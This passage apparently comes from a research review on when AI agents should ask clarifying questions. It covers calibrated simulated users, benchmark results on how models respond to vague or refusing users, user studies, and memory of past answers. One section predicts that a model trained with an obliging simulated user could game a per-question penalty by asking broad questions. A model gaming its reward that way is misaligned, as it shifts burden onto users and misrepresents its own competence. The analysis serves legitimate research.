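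Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They didn't need to be experts because they could see the missing facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An uncalibrated language model playing the operator with the same facts and rules left out the correcting fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

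The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out more often with the simulated operator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions). After revisions, the figures fell to 6.1% and 7.6%. The simulated operator's fuller corrections probably helped the agent recover from its worse start.

The researchers then built a calibrated operator, CalOp. For each reply, a program chooses a type of reaction, a number of facts and a length, based on how often each occurred in the human participants' replies. One language-model call then selects the facts that the agent asked about, and another writes the reply in the style of the human ones. CalOp withheld the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans. Across 11 measures, its average distance from the human replies was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the uncalibrated operator. This comparison may be too favorable to CalOp because it includes some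 of the replies the researchers used for calibration.

More realistic replies changed the agent's results only slightly. In one run of 24 tasks with CalOp, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 16 impossible first plans and ended with 20 optimal plans. With the uncalibrated operator, it made 14 impossible first plans and ended with 17 optimal ones.

### Which facts agents ask about

The main test used CalOp and all 43 tasks. The last two columns show the share of each kind of fact the agent learned before submitting its first plan.

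| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Useful facts | Similar but useless facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The agents learned useful facts only slightly more often than useless ones, and on 17 larger tasks that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these larger tasks but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the useless ones.

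The agents had a solver, which they could have used to choose better questions. Before asking when vehicle 2 must return, an agent could try an earlier deadline in its own model and see whether the best plan changes. If the plan stays the same, the agent can use the question for something else.

Rejections from the operator helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked any questions. Its average loss fell from 0.98 on its first plan to 0.62 after up to two revisions. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. A training reward based only on the final plan would therefore give an agent much of the credit for fixing mistakes that the user had to catch.

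### Users who don't cooperate

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do after six kinds of reply to a clarifying question. It used 1,020 ambiguous requests and replies written by a language model, for a total of 6,120 conversations. The model being tested was supposed to answer the request after a precise answer or a refusal, and to ask again after any other reply. The table summarizes the scores of ten models, all from 2025 or earlier.

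| User's reply | Right response | Average correct | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 65.8% | 36.8–96.6% |
| Vague | Ask again | 77.3% | 36.5–95.5% |
| Off-topic | Ask again | 83.5% | 60.3–96.1% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 78.9% | 42.4–97.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 73.3% | 38.8–93.7% |
| Refusal | Answer | 44.4% | 14.5–72.9% |

Models had the most trouble with refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again after more than 85% of them. Qwen2.5 7B did best on refusals and precise answers but worst on the other four kinds of reply, probably because it tends to answer regardless of what the user says. Some models thus seem to generally tend to ask or to answer, and to pay too little attention to the reply.

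The low scores after precise answers are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues didn't list the details each request needed, so a sensible question about a second missing detail would count as a mistake. When the user refuses to clarify, the model should still answer the monthly report request, ideally noting its assumption. It should decline a request to delete customers, but the benchmark only lets it ask or answer.

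Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially as conversations get longer. Part of the decline in later turns seems to come from the scoring, which appears to count a second turn as correct only if the first was correct too. This lowers the score even if the model's judgment hasn't changed. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 53.4% of the time on the first turn and 71.2% of the time after the user's reply, but its published second-turn score is 38.0%, the product of the two. The other models' scores follow the same pattern.

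The benchmark has the same number of conversations of each kind, so it doesn't show how often real users refuse or say "just go with your best guess". The studies with people don't report this either, so the one-in-five rate in the earlier calculation is only an illustration.

### What an obliging simulator can teach

If the simulated user always explains what "inactive" means, the answer is worth 0.4 and the model learns to ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.4. If only half of real users give a usable answer, asking is worth 0.2. A model trained with the simulated user would then ask too often when the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.4.

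A simulated user that answers too helpfully can also encourage overly broad questions. Suppose a request is missing four details and the training reward drops by 0.1 for each question. Asking about each detail separately lowers the reward by 0.4. If the simulated user answers "Is there anything else I should know?" by listing all four, the model gets the same information and the reward drops by only 0.1. A real user may not think of any of them. Ask2Decide prevents this by having the operator answer only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" gets no information.

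These are predictions. Zhou and colleagues warn that unrealistic simulated users could lead developers to optimize agents in the wrong direction, but they didn't train any agents to test this. Models can ask too many questions after training with simulated users, as the 7B model trained with CIGAsk did. But CIGAsk's reward put more weight on asking than on holding back, so this case doesn't show that an obliging user was the cause. Penalties for questions can limit the problem, but only if they reflect how much questions burden real people.

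### Do people mind questions?

Few experiments have tested whether people prefer a model that asks questions. In one of the best controlled, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied with the assistant than the other half (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), felt that it understood them better, and mostly didn't find the questions much extra effort.

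However, they also checked its answers less carefully, spending an average of 55 seconds on each, compared with 81 seconds for people who got no questions. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), so the questions seem to have made them more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good answers from bad.

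The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. In one case, it asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended one that suited their choice but would arrive after the installation deadline. People accepted 60% of answers with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was on another topic. The answers also matched people's stated preferences, which may explain part of the difference. Similarly, a user who has just explained what "inactive" means may be less likely to notice that the report counts the 90 days from the wrong date.

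In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that Google had developed from Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly with reinforcement learning, to ask about people's health concerns. The 130 participants tried both it and the original model on their own questions. They found the new assistant more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The new assistant also displayed its answers in a separate column, so its questions may not fully explain why participants found it more helpful.

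Only one of ten participants directly answered the questions that an earlier version asked. Some hadn't noticed them among the long answers, and one thought they were rhetorical. Testing with a simulated user who always replies would hide this problem. In a previous round, all ten participants had answered a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer, and eight preferred it to one that answered immediately.

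People can tolerate many questions when each is quick to answer. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowd workers answered an average of 15 questions per product, typically in five seconds each, and 95% of their answers were correct. Users in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) also averaged 11 to 21 questions, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, so a model that treats every reply as certain would sometimes rule out the right product.

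There is less evidence about coding. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) reports that users strongly preferred a coding assistant trained to ask clarifying questions. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask, leaves the effect on developers' effort to future work. Preferences also vary from person to person. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that training on simulated people could identify what users care about, such as timing and the assistant's independence, but not exactly what each user wanted.

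### Remembering earlier answers

A model can ask fewer questions if it remembers what the user said last time. If the user explained in November that "inactive" means no purchase in 90 days, the model shouldn't need to ask again when it prepares the December report.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, built a benchmark called CAPA to test this with coding assistants. It contains 600 simulated sessions in which users repeatedly leave out the same kind of information. For example, a user might say "normalize" and always mean the same one of two common formulas. The assistant sees five finished sessions with a user, then gets a new request from that user. Across 12 models, seeing these sessions raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points and the share solved within eight turns by 6.8 points.

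A test with three of the models showed that much of the gain didn't depend on knowing the user. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in its first reply.

| Model | No history | Other users' sessions | Same user's sessions | Same user's sessions, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |

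For GPT-5.5, other users' sessions helped almost as much as the user's own. Those sessions may only have encouraged the model to write code immediately instead of asking first. The tasks also come from HumanEval, a well-known benchmark from 2021, so a model may recognize a task and already know what the full instruction required. GLM-5.2 provides better evidence of learning about the user, because it gained 12 points more from the user's own sessions than from other users' sessions.

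In the last column, another language-model call first checked whether the old sessions settled the new ambiguity. If they did, it pointed the assistant to the most useful session, and if not, it passed on what was still unclear. Two general-purpose memory systems mostly did worse than giving the model the full sessions, perhaps because they store facts about users without identifying how those users usually resolve an ambiguity.

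Memory can also lead to a silent assumption. The user who meant 90 days without a purchase in November may mean closed accounts in December because that report is for a different department. CAPA can't test this, because each simulated user's habits stay the same. A model can guard against it by stating the definition it remembered: "As in last month's report, I counted customers with no purchase in 90 days as inactive."
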